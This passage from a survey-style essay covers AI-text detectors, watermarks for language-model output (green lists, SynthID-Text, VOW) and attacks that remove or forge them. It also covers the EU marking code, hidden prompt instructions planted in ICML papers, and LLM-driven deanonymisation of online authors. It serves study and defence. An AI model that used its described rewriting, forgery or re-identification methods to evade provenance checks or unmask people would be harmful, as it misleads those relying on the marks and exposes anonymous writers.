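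More text also doesn't help an innocent person whose style resembles the machine's. Someone who uses a comma in 55% of sentences would be wrongly flagged about 95% of the time on 400 sentences, and less often on a shorter text. The longer text gives a better measurement of the person's habits, which the detector classifies as a machine's. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that if a model's writing closely resembles that of one group of people, a detector must either miss much of the model's text or wrongly flag that group's.

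Weixin Liang and colleagues found in 2023 that detectors often wrongly labelled essays by non-native English speakers as AI-written, apparently because the wording was predictable. When the researchers had a chatbot make the essays sound more like a native speaker's, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

### Whether the gap shrinks

Neither proof gives the size of the gap between human and machine text. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, but call a precise analysis of the assumption "quite difficult", since nobody can list all possible texts and their probabilities. They tested this in two experiments. In an invented language with three-token texts, where they could calculate the total variation distance (TV) exactly, larger networks came closer to the true distribution. They also compared four sizes of GPT-2 with the kind of web text the models were trained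 on, sorting all tokens into five groups to make the counting manageable. The estimated TV fell as the models grew.

Results for GPT-2 are thin evidence about chatbots. GPT-2 was trained only to imitate text, but companies also train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, which can pull their style away from ordinary writing. Mitchell and colleagues make this point, and argue that total variation distance (TV) may not track a model's size because DetectGPT still did well on the largest models then open to the public. Their results are less clear, since DetectGPT's AUROC on Wikipedia passages fell from 0.99 for GPT-2 to 0.79 for GPT-NeoX. That drop doesn't settle the question either, because a better detector might have found differences that DetectGPT missed.

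I think the gap between AI and human writing depends mainly on what people train the model to do. A company that wants helpful answers has little reason to make its model write like an average student, but someone trying to evade detection does. Sadasivan and colleagues expect attackers to train models to imitate particular groups of people.

### Training a rewriter and a detector together

Rewriting machine text might make it harder to detect, but the rewriter is also a language model and may leave patterns of its own. *RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023) tested this by training a rewriter and a detector against each other. A language model first wrote continuations of the openings of 160,000 web documents. The rewriter then reworded each continuation and was rewarded with the detector's estimate of the probability that a person had written it. The detector trained on the human documents, the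 original machine text and the rewritten machine text. The two steps alternated until the detector's AUROC on separate test texts stopped improving.

Hu and colleagues repeated this for eight language models and tested the detectors on news, Wikipedia passages, stories and essays by non-native speakers. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Machine text, not rewritten | Rewritten by RADAR's own rewriter | Rewritten by GPT-3.5 |
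|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| DetectGPT | 0.867 | 0.159 | 0.434 |
| OpenAI's 2019 classifier | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |

RADAR's score against GPT-3.5 is the most informative, because GPT-3.5 was not used in the training. By the bound, an AUROC of 0.857 requires a TV of at least 0.46, so rewriting by GPT-3.5 left a wide gap between machine and human text. DetectGPT's 0.159 is also far from the 0.5 of random guessing. It rated the rewritten text as more human than real human text, and a checker who knew about the rewriting could have reversed the test and scored 0.841. Rewriting changed the text without making it match human writing, much as the disguising programs of 2022 left traces that a recogniser could learn.

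Repeated rewriting by GPT-3.5 did not generally make detection harder for Hu and colleagues' detector, which also held up against Dipper. This robustness came with slightly worse results on text that nobody had rewritten, though a different balance between the kinds of training text improved both scores for one of the models. The detector was still weak on essays by non-native speakers, with an AUROC of 0.763 after rewriting by GPT-3.5. The paper reports no detection rates at a low false-positive rate, so a school could not tell from these results how many students it would wrongly accuse.

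The training did settle in the detector's favour, but the test was limited. The rewriter was a fairly small model, and Hu and colleagues kept the version of the detector that scored best. GPT-3.5 and Dipper had not been trained against it. An adaptive attacker would take the finished, fixed detector and train a new rewriter until its output passes. The published image defences of 2018 were at the same disadvantage. Hu and colleagues thank two people for sending examples that weaken their detectors.

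Training a detector this way also improves the rewriter, which gives the developer a better tool for evasion. Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare the trained rewriters with the model they started from, and it rated the trained ones higher.

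## Watermarks in AI text and their removal, 2023 to 2026

The detectors of 2023 looked for unintended differences between human and machine writing. A company that runs a model can create a difference deliberately by using a secret rule to steer some of the model's word choices. Anyone who knows the rule can later test whether a text follows it. The limit that Sadasivan and colleagues proved still applies, but the company can widen the gap between its own text and human text, at least until someone has another model rewrite the text.

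### Counting green words

John Kirchenbauer, Jonas Geiping and colleagues proposed the best-known watermark in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word (strictly, each token), a program shuffles the vocabulary using a random-looking number computed from the preceding word and a secret key. The first part of the shuffled list, say a quarter, becomes the *green list* for that position, and the rest is red. The program then adds a fixed amount δ to the model's score for every green word, which multiplies the word's weight by e^δ. If δ is 1.1, the weight triples, so green words that had a combined 25% chance now have 50%.

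The next position gets a new shuffle, so no word is green everywhere. A checker who has the key repeats the shuffles, counts the green words and computes

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

where *T* is the number of words, *G* is the number of green ones and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. Somebody who writes without the key hits the green list by chance about γ*T* times, and the denominator is the typical random variation around that number. With γ at 0.25:

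| Text | Words | Green words | Expected by chance | Typical variation | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, half the words green | 200 | 100 | 50 | 6.1 | 8.2 |
| After rewriting that leaves a quarter of the surplus | 200 | 62.5 | 50 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Longer text after the same rewriting | 1,000 | 312.5 | 250 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Fewer than one human text in 10,000 reaches a *z* of 4, so 4 is a reasonable threshold. Roughly one in 50 reaches 2, so a checker who used 2 as the threshold would accuse many innocent people. The longer text stays detectable after the same rewriting because small differences add up with length, as Chakraborty and colleagues argue.

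The formula treats the words as independent, but a repeated phrase gets the same colours each time. *VOW* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts each combination of a word and its context only once. With the threshold set for ten false alarms in a million unmarked texts, its detector raised six, while a variant of the green-list method in which colours depend on the four preceding words raised 136. A company has to measure its detector's actual false-alarm rate before anybody relies on it.

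Watermarks are hard to detect in short texts, even unaltered ones. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three watermarks on texts of 50 tokens, and the detectors missed 70% to 83% of the marked texts. The formula probably explains much of this. If half of 50 words are green, *z* is 4.1, so chance decides whether the text passes a threshold of 4.

The watermark also works only where the model has a choice of words. If the model gives a red word a 99.9% chance of coming next, tripling the weight of the green words raises their combined chance to only 0.3%. A larger δ would force more green words into the text but also make it worse. When Luan and colleagues applied the green-list method to a small model, its score fell from 81% to 76% on school mathematics problems and from 55% to 46% on programming tasks.

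### SynthID-Text and the secret key

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024, favours no word on average. The model draws several candidates for the next word from its probabilities. SynthID-Text then uses the key and the preceding words to give each candidate a score that looks random, and picks the candidate with the best score.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and the program draws two candidates. Half the time it draws the same word twice and uses that word. Otherwise it uses whichever word the key ranks higher. In a context where the key ranks "overcast" higher, the model writes "overcast" 75% of the time. In other contexts the key ranks "grey" higher, and over many contexts each word appears as often as it would have without the mark. A checker with the key recomputes the scores and averages them. Ng, Ngo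 and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Vaporizer*, measured an average of 0.563 for marked text and 0.501 for unmarked text, a small difference that becomes reliable only over many words.

Google has deployed SynthID-Text in its Gemini models. Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (August 2026) that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text worldwide. According to Anthropic, Google tested the effect on quality by serving a watermarked model to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

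Anyone who has a watermark's key can check a text for the mark, but can also work out which words carry it and replace them, or write new text that passes the test. So a company keeps its key secret and checks texts that other people send it. Sebastian Raschka, an independent AI researcher, points out that without the key, someone removing the mark doesn't know which words carry it and has to change a great many, which may make the text worse.

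Each company has its own key, so a test with Anthropic's key can't detect text written by Gemini. The test also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. If a student writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it, the translation will correctly test positive, although the ideas and argument are the student's own. A school would need a rule about translation before using the result.

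### How edits wear the mark down

In the original green-list method, each word's colour depends on the word before it, so replacing one word also reshuffles the list for the next. Luan and colleagues use the two preceding words, so one replacement reshuffles the colours of three words. Suppose a rewriter replaces 30% of the words at random. If a word's colour depended only on the word itself, 70% of the green surplus would survive. With one preceding word, 49% survives, because both words have to be intact. With two preceding words, 34% survives, and with four, 17%. Shorter contexts also kept more of the watermark after rewriting in Luan and colleagues' experiments.

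In *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* (2024), Xuandong Zhao and colleagues used a single green list of favoured words for the whole text. But anyone who collects enough marked text can work out the list by counting which words appear more often than usual.

### The impossibility argument and the reply to it

Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2024) that no watermark can withstand a patient attacker who has two tools. One checks whether an altered text is still as good an answer as before, and the other proposes small changes that have a fair chance of preserving the quality. The attacker repeatedly changes a small piece of the marked text, keeping each change only if the quality has held. He needs neither the watermark's key nor access to its detector.

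After enough rounds, the text has changed so much that it is close to a random pick from all the good answers to the same question. The detector can flag very few of those answers, because people without the model could have written them and a detector that flagged most good answers would be useless. It therefore almost certainly doesn't flag the attacker's text.

In the green-list example, suppose each round replaces one random word of the 200 with an equally good word, which is green a quarter of the time, and the colours come from a fixed list. The surplus of green words then shrinks to 199/200 of its previous size each round. After about 142 accepted changes *z* falls below 4, and after about 277 it reaches 2. A few hundred calls to a cheap language model would be enough.

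The proof holds only if small steps can reach a wide range of good answers in a reasonable time. This is harder for a sonnet than for an essay, because changing one rhyme spoils the sonnet until another line changes too. The attacker's ability to judge quality matters more. *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units* (Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum, 2026) tested an attacker who had the company's detector and secret key but no judge of quality. With the largest search, 85% of the rewrites of text carrying the paper's own watermark got past the detector, but fewer than half of those kept the content well enough. An attacker with a good judge could have thrown out the bad ones and tried again.

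An attacker with a very good judge of text quality probably also has a very good model, and so doesn't need the marked text. Diaa and colleagues restrict their attacker to weaker models for this reason. A text watermark matters only while the marked model is better than the unmarked models an attacker can run.

Zhao and colleagues offer a more modest guarantee, which is compatible with the impossibility result because it covers only a limited number of changes. With a fixed list, replacing one word alters the green count by at most one. To get *z* below 4, an attacker who knows the list must replace at least 26 of the 200 words in the example, or 196 in a 1,000-word text where half the words are green. An attacker who doesn't know the list will replace red words as often as green ones, and a quarter of the replacements will be green. Each replacement then lowers the green count by 0.25 on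 average, so this attacker needs about 104 replacements in the short text and 784 in the long one.

Someone who corrects a few sentences or trims a paragraph stays far below those numbers, so the mark survives ordinary editing. A program that rewords everything exceeds them in seconds. Ng and colleagues tested the fixed-list method against both kinds of change. Marked texts had an average *z* of 8.4. Deleting up to 10% of the tokens lowered it to 6.1, swapping up to 30% of the content words for synonyms lowered it to 5.5, and translating the text into German, French or Spanish and back lowered it to between 6.0 and 6.5. Pegasus, a neural rewriting program, lowered it to 0.9.

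Ng and colleagues report that Pegasus removed the watermark from only 23% of the texts, but they counted a removal only when *z* fell below 0. That definition is odd because unmarked text itself averages −0.5 and no sensible checker would flag a text at 1. The highest *z* of any text after Pegasus was 3.5, so a checker with a threshold of 4 would have missed them all.

Their figures for SynthID-Text need a similar correction, because they counted the watermark as removed only when a text's score fell below 0.5, which is about the average for unmarked text. By that measure, synonym swaps removed the mark in 11% of cases. But the average score after the swaps was 0.510, only one standard deviation above the unmarked average. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of unmarked texts would catch only about a tenth of the swapped texts. The swaps also produced more than ten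 times as many grammatical errors, so most people would not want the result.

### Why the tests of 2026 disagree

Two more designs change where the mark sits. te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, train a preference for green words into the model itself, and Diaa and colleagues attach the mark to the meaning of short stretches of text instead of to single words. The five sets of tests look contradictory side by side:

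| Test | Mark | Rewriter | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | Green words, depending on the two preceding words | GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.4% of 200-token texts detected | Under 10% detected |
| Ng and colleagues | Green words from one fixed list | Pegasus | Average *z* of 8.4 | Average *z* of 0.9 |
| Tamim and Khan | Two green-list methods and SynthID-Text | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17–30% of 50-token texts detected | 0–2% of those still detected |
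| te Lintelo and colleagues | Green words, trained into the model | Qwen2.5-7B | 95% and 92% detected, for two models | 35% and 57% detected |
| Diaa and colleagues | Meaning of parts of sentences | Qwen2.5-3B, choosing among up to 64 versions of each part | 97% detected | 11% lost the mark and kept the content |

A more capable rewriter removes more of a watermark. Luan and colleagues rewrote texts carrying their own watermark with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna, and detection fell below 10% against both, even at a false-positive rate of 1%. When they only replaced 30% of the eligible words with synonyms, detection stayed above 85% on long enough texts. After te Lintelo and colleagues rewrote their marked texts with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that runs on a home computer, between a third and just over half were still detected. The watermark designs also differ, so the rewriter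 doesn't explain the whole gap between the two studies.

A watermark can stay detectable after weak rewriting if the text is long enough, but length helps little against strong rewriting. In the green-list example, if rewriting leaves a quarter of the surplus, *z* reaches 4 at about 770 words. If it leaves a twentieth, reaching the same *z* takes about 19,000 words. Few people would need to test anything that long, except a book or a large batch of posts from one account.

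Tamim and Khan report 100% removal for the two green-list methods, but this result rests on very few texts. For one method, all 100 rewrites came from the nine marked texts that the detector had flagged before rewriting. They tested an open-source copy of SynthID-Text, which may do worse than Google's own system. They also imagine a defence lawyer who rewrites a marked text in court, shows that the detector no longer flags it and argues that the evidence is gone. That argument is weak because rewriting a copy doesn't change the original. A stronger argument would be that the detector flags unmarked text too often. The open-source SynthID-Text detector flagged 10 of 184 rewritten human texts, or 5.4%, which is far too high for a court.

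### Marks in the model and marks in the meaning

SynthID-Text and the usual green-list methods work during text generation, so someone with a copy of the model can run it without them. te Lintelo and colleagues address this for *mixture-of-experts* models, in which each word passes through only a few of many sub-networks, or experts. They use a secret seed to pick three experts and train them to favour green words. To test a text, the company runs it through its own copy of the model to see where those three experts were active, and counts green words only there.

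Somebody who steals the model can't easily find the three experts. Disabling all 104 candidates in one model removed the mark but lowered its benchmark accuracy by 5.3 percentage points. After the marked model was trained for 1,000 more steps on ordinary text, the detector still caught 60% to 66% of its texts. The mark also carried over to an ordinary model trained on the marked model's output, and the detector caught about 80% of that model's texts. The method fails if the thief also gets the version from before the marking, since comparing the two would reveal the experts. When texts are 100 tokens long, the detector catches only about half of the marked ones.

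Watermarks based on meaning use an *encoder*, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. A secret key selects some regions of the space of possible lists, and the company's program generates candidate sentences until one falls in a selected region. Rewording a sentence should change its list only slightly, so the new version should usually stay in the same region.

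Diaa and colleagues got around this in four such designs. Their attacker writes several versions of each piece of the text and keeps the one farthest from the original, as measured by a public encoder. The attacker may also reorder, split and merge sentences. In some designs the previous sentence determines which regions count, so reordering alone disrupts detection. Without knowing the key, the attacker removed the mark and kept the content in 33% to 48% of the texts.

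Their own design uses the same regions throughout the text and marks pieces shorter than a sentence, which cut the attacker's success rate to 11% against a detector that wrongly flags 5% of innocent texts. With a detector that wrongly flags 1%, which is still high for a school, the attacker succeeded 21% of the time. The design also requires the company to draw about 107 candidates for every sentence, compared with about 5 in the design it builds on, and a language model's average rating of the marked text's quality fell from 81% to 76%. Diaa and colleagues tested their attacker at seven levels of effort, from one version of each piece to 64, but they used only one, small rewriting model for this attack.

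### Forged marks

An attacker may also want to put a mark on text that the company's model never wrote, to make the company look responsible for a libel or to get an innocent writer accused of using AI. The trick with stored outputs, in which a malicious teacher asks a chatbot to paraphrase a student's essay, fails here because the paraphrase gets the mark and the essay doesn't, but there are other ways to forge a mark.

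Luan and colleagues built VOW so that an organisation could check its own documents without showing them to the AI company. The organisation sends encrypted questions about the words, and the company answers with a proof that it used the right key. The organisation learns the colour of every word, and a forger can use the service to learn the same thing. In their test, a small model proposed its two likeliest next words. The forger asked the service about the first, used it if it was green, and otherwise tried the second. This took about 450 questions for a 300-word text and made three quarters of the words green instead of half. All 1,000 forgeries passed a test that ordinary text passes about once in 100,000 tries.

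A service that gives only an overall score can leak the same information if the forger sends two texts that differ in one word and compares the scores. A company could watch for long runs of nearly identical texts, but in VOW it can't read them, because the encryption that protects an honest organisation's documents also hides the forger's.

A *digital signature* can stop forgery. The company signs with a private key, and anybody can check the result with a public key, which can't be used to sign. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues embed such a signature in the words of the text itself, so nobody without the private key can make a new text that passes. But a signature is valid only for the exact text it signs, and changing a few words is enough to break it. Ng and colleagues tried nine kinds of edit on this scheme, from swapping neighbouring words to full rewriting, and each removed the mark every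 time. The signature also takes about 1,000 tokens to embed, and in tests by Luan and colleagues it almost destroyed a small model's ability to solve mathematics problems.

This conflict affects any watermark that resists removal, because the mark must still be detectable after someone has changed, say, a tenth of the words. An attacker can take a genuine answer from a company's model and use those changes to reverse its advice on how much of a medicine to take, and the detector will still attribute the result to the company.

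Choosing the context length involves a similar trade-off. A green list that depends on many preceding words is hard to reconstruct from samples, which hinders forgers, but each edit then damages more of the watermark. In principle, a watermark based on meaning could avoid this trade-off if its encoder kept paraphrases close together and moved a sentence far away when someone inserted "not". Diaa and colleagues studied only removal, so their results do not show whether current encoders do this. Luan and colleagues note that there is no agreed formal definition of a meaning-preserving edit, which makes the goal itself hard to define.

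### The European Union's Code of Practice

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to put machine-readable marks on what their models generate, and to make the marking effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a company can meet this duty, and signing it is voluntary. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). By the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), about 190 organisations had signed, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the part on marking.

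For images, audio, video and text inside files such as documents, the Code calls for both a signed label in the file's metadata and an invisible watermark in the content. The label is easy to remove and the watermark is easy to forge, so each makes up for the other's weakness. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it gets only the watermark. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt very short text but want a watermark on anything over 200 tokens, though they concede that it may be less reliable at that length than in very long text. They allow companies to compensate by restricting the text detector to verified experts.

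That restriction may help more against forgery than against error. A forger like the one in VOW needs hundreds of answers from the detector, and an expert with an account is easier to hold responsible than an anonymous visitor. But teachers and editors who aren't among the experts can't check a text directly. Anthropic has said it will offer a detection service to outside programs and is still working out the details.

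Anyone checking a text currently has to try each company's detector. According to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, the Code gives companies until 2 February 2027 to connect their detectors, for instance through a common standard that sends each query to the right one. The Code also mentions logging, in which the company keeps a record of its output, much like the retrieval defence of Krishna and colleagues. The first draft required logging where necessary, but the law firm Freshfields notes that the final version makes it optional. This is better for users' privacy, but companies no longer have to use the one method that still worked almost as well after a text had been rewritten once.

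The robustness requirement leaves companies room to choose their own tests. Until recognised benchmarks exist, a company may show compliance through documented tests of its own, which national authorities can review. The 2026 results depend heavily on the choice of rewriter, so a company that tests against word swaps and one that tests against GPT-5.6 Luna could report very different figures for the same watermark. The Code does not require a model to carry a mark if its developer stays outside the EU market, and a person who wants unmarked text can use such a model.

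### People who leave the mark alone

A watermark that any rewriting program can remove is still useful, because many people never use such a program. Suppose AI wrote 100 of a school's 1,000 essays, and 60 of those students handed in the chatbot's answer unchanged. A watermark detector that catches 99% of intact text would identify about 59 of them. If it wrongly flags one in 100,000 human-written essays, the expected number of false flags among the other 900 is 0.009. Even if AI wrote only 10 of the essays and 6 were unchanged, almost every flag would be correct, whereas about 7 in 10 flags were wrong for the earlier example's detector, which had a 2% false-positive rate.

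A negative result, by contrast, means very little. The other 40 students rewrote their essays or used an unmarked model, and their essays test the same as essays written without AI. The watermark is a free check, but it catches only unaltered text. If every student who uses AI is calculating, as the game between writer and checker assumes, they all rewrite and the mark catches nobody. Real students are lazier and less well informed, and some don't know the mark exists, so it still catches some of them. It may catch fewer as word processors add a button for rewriting.

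Academic reviewing has used an even weaker mark. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine-learning conference ICML detected 795 AI-generated reviews in 2026, about 1% of the total, by hiding instructions in the papers under review. When a reviewer gives such a paper to a chatbot, the hidden instructions tell the chatbot to leave a recognisable trace in its review.

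Chatbots don't follow such instructions reliably. When Liu and colleagues asked 14 models to favour a given set of words, the resulting AUROC never exceeded 0.66. Gemini 3 Pro followed an instruction to favour words starting with certain letters so thoroughly that its text became very unnatural. A reviewer could also have defeated the method by reading the instructions or rewording the review afterwards. Even so, 795 reviews contained the trace, and nobody knows how many other reviewers used a chatbot and hid it.

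## Identifying authors and rewriting text to prevent it, 2023 to 2026

Attackers can rewrite text to remove a watermark, but anonymous authors can also rewrite their own text as a defence against being identified. Before 2023, people trying to identify an anonymous author relied mostly on habits of style. Language models let them also use the text's content, which can stay the same when the wording changes.

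### Guessing facts about a writer

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) measured how much a model can work out about people from their ordinary posts. They collected 5,814 comments by 520 Reddit users and spent about 112 hours labelling the users by hand with facts such as age, location, occupation and income. In one example, a commuter complains about always getting stuck at an intersection "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, which is known for that way of turning across traffic.

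GPT-4 was the best of the nine models tested. Its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses did 95.2% of the time. The researchers could see which forum each comment came from and use a search engine, while the model saw only the comments. Their labels were careful guesses, since nobody asked the users, so the figures show that GPT-4 read the comments about as well as a diligent person would. It did so at about a hundredth of the cost and 240 times as fast. Most Reddit users had been safe because nobody would spend that many hours on them, and GPT-4 removed that protection.

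Commercial masking gave only limited protection. The researchers ran the comments through a Microsoft Azure tool that replaces places, dates, organisations and similar items with asterisks. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, compared with 86% before. Masking lowered its accuracy by 41 percentage points on the easiest facts, which people had mostly stated outright, but by only 8 points on the hardest.

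### A guesser that guides the rewriter

The masking tool finds names and dates but doesn't detect what a reader could infer from the rest of the text. The 2024 anonymiser of Staab and colleagues addresses such inferences by using one model to guess personal facts and a second to rewrite the text that revealed them. In each round, the first model receives only the latest version of the text. The process repeats until that model can no longer guess any of the facts the user wants to hide, or until it reaches a fixed number of rounds. In one example, the first round removed direct references to the writer's sex, and the next dealt with subtler phrases that still revealed it.

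| Text that GPT-4 received | Facts it guessed correctly |
|---|---|
| Original comments | 86.7% |
| After Azure's masking | 66.3% |
| After three rounds of guessing and rewriting | 45.3% |
| After five rounds | 41.6% |

Much of the protection came from the guesses. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments without them, five rounds gave less protection than two rounds with them. The rewritten texts were also more usable than Azure's masked ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, fifty people rated the rewritten texts 0.89 for readability and 0.73 for preserved meaning, and Azure's 0.38 and 0.47. Extra rounds of rewriting gave more protection but preserved less meaning, and the rating for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round to 0.67 after three.

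Some of the remaining 41.6% is less worrying than it looks. After three rounds, GPT-4 could still name the writer's country in 46% of cases but the city, which narrows the search far more, in only 1.3%. Some correct guesses also rest on stereotypes. A model that reads a comment about shades of lipstick will guess that the writer is a woman, and an anonymiser can't prevent this without removing the mention of lipstick.

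Larger models were better at both guessing and anonymising, and Staab and colleagues infer that better anonymisation can offset the growing threat. This holds only if the writer's guesser is as good as the attacker's, because the loop removes only the clues that its own guesser notices. An attacker who reads the post three years later will have a better one. Using a strong anonymiser on a company's servers also means sending that company the original text, as *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) points out. Llama 3.1 70B, which people can run on their own hardware, came close to GPT-4 in the 2024 tests, so this is less of a problem for those who can afford the hardware.

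### From facts to a name

A few facts can be enough to identify a person. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination of ZIP code, birth date and gender is unique for about 87% of Americans. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Simon Lermen and colleagues tested whether models could work out a person's name from their posts.

Researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose accounts linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each person's posts and removed names, links and account handles. An *agent*, a model that can carry out a series of steps by itself, such as web searches, then tried to identify each person. It named 226 of the 338 correctly and 25 wrongly, which is 67% recall at 90% precision. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or roughly $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

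People who put their real name on an account are probably less careful in their posts than people who are hiding, so 67% is too high for the second group. A smaller test avoided this problem by using interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, which Anthropic had published after removing identifying details. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and the researchers judged nine of the names correct after checking by hand.

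For larger searches, Lermen and colleagues split the work into four stages. In one test, the attacker had 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model first condensed each account's posts into a short biography (extract). A program then used an encoder to pick the 100 accounts whose biographies were closest in meaning to each LinkedIn profile (search). A cheap model chose the most likely match among the 100, or none, and a stronger model compared the chosen account with the profile in detail (reason). The attacker gave a name only when the stronger model's stated confidence passed a threshold (calibrate).

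| Method | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|
| Older method, comparing employers, cities, programming languages and similar items | 0.1% |
| Extract and search only | 4.4% |
| All four stages | 45.1% |

Most of the gain came from having a model read a shortlist, which investigators used to do by hand. At 90% precision, recall fell slowly as the pool grew, from 68% among 1,000 accounts to 55% among 89,000. Extrapolating gives about 45% among a million, though nobody has tested a pool that size. Recall rose steeply with how much people had revealed. When the researchers matched people across film forums on Reddit, recall at 90% precision was 3% for users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% for those who had mentioned ten or more.

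### When most accounts have no match

Everyone the attacker looked for in these tests was somewhere in the pool. In practice, many anonymous writers have no named account to find, and precision then falls, as it did for the essay detector when AI essays became rare. Lermen and colleagues give the relation as

precision = *πT* / (*πT* + *πW* + (1 − *π*)*F*)

where *π* is the share of the people sought who do have a match in the pool. *T* is the share of those people whom the attacker identifies correctly, and *W* is the share whom he links to the wrong account. *F* is the false-alarm rate, the share of people without a match for whom he gives a name anyway.

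Suppose *T* is 0.5, *W* is 0.02 and *F* is 0.001, and the attacker tries to identify a million people.

| People who have a match | Correct names | Wrong names for people with a match | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 500,000 | 20,000 | 0 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | 200 | 990 | 81% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 2 | 1,000 | 5% |

The first row applies to an employer who knows that one of 200 employees wrote a post. The last row, where 19 of every 20 names are wrong, may apply to a police force that compares every anonymous account on a platform with a list of activists.

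Lermen and colleagues are more worried because they think the attack is more likely to succeed. They report that recall at 90% precision stays at about 9% even when only one person in 10,000 has a match. That requires a false-alarm rate of at most about one in a million, but they had only 5,000 people without a match on whom to measure it. A single false alarm among those 5,000 would have cut the precision to about 4%, so the 9% must come from a threshold that produced none. But a true rate of 1 in 2,000 could easily produce no false alarms among 5,000 people, and at that rate fewer than one in 50 of the names the attack gives would be right. The experiment does show that the attack works when the attacker has good reason to think the person is in the pool.

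### Anonymising against a model that can search

An anonymiser that hides eight standard facts may miss a detail that a search engine can use, such as an unusual research project. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) compared anonymisers on 53 interviews for which an agent had found a person with verifiable evidence. The 53 came from a larger set of 1,250 interviews in the same Anthropic collection.

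Their own program, AURA, runs a model with web search to list the details that could identify the particular person, and does so only once to keep the cost down. A loop much like the one from 2024 then marks the risky passages. Another model writes several less specific replacements for each one, and the program keeps the replacement that reveals the least. If there is a tie, it keeps the one that loses less of the content.

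| Anonymiser | Interviews identified, of 53, by three attackers |
|---|---|
| Masking of names, dates and similar items | 26–40 |
| The 2024 loop, with its eight standard facts | 10–12 |
| AURA, with a list of details for each person | 0–7 |

The test favours the attacker, who succeeds if any name he offers is right. It also covers only people who were identifiable to begin with, about 4% of the 1,250. AURA kept 72% to 76% of the pairings between a fact about the interviewee and something they had said, which are what a researcher would want to study.

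Later attackers were stronger. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested them on 822 invented interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit question-and-answer forum and had public web pages, so the right answer was always known. The five best set-ups each named 47% to 48% of the people. With web search switched off, three models that anyone can download still named 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. When a search returned the right person, the models identified them in more than 88% of cases, so an anonymiser has to keep the person out of the search results.

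With names masked, at least one attacker still succeeded on 85% of a sample of interviews that had been identifiable before. Wen and Li also tried replacing telling details with plausible false ones, which halved the average accuracy. Several models detected that the false details contradicted the rest of the interview and treated them as transcript errors, so a false detail works only if it is consistent with the text that remains.

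### Naming the author of a single text

Most of these attempts to name people used a pool of accounts or a search engine. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) used neither in *Frontier models need only one text*, a preprint of 1 December. They gave each model one text and a short prompt asking who had written it, with no list of candidate authors and no writing samples. They also tested whether models could tell human from AI writing.

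Their largest test used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for the machine-learning conference ICML in 2020. The conference never published the reviews or who wrote each one, so no model can have memorised the answers. One member of the research team had been the conference's programme co-chair, and he ran this test alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, Claude Opus 5.5 for 49%, Google's Gemini 4 Argon for 38%, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol for 22%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only model in the test that anyone can download, for 5%. When Fable 5.2 also received the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its accuracy on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. The highest possible score was 84%, because some reviewers kept their names off the list.

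In 2012 the best recogniser, given samples from each of 100,000 blogs, identified the author of one set of posts in five. Fable 5.2 needed no samples, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Fable 5.2 came out in November 2026, more than six years after the reviewers had written, so they could not have learned of this risk by checking every recogniser available in 2020.

The models did best on people whose writing was probably in their training data. Desai and colleagues had no access to that data, so they gave each model only a name or username and asked it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 attributed none of the ICML reviews by people it rated 0 and 76% of those by people it rated 3. On Reddit, it named the account behind 31% of comments overall, but 69% for accounts with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year and 2%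 for accounts with none. For Opus 5.5, the familiarity rating predicted success better than posting activity did (AUROC 0.89 against 0.78).

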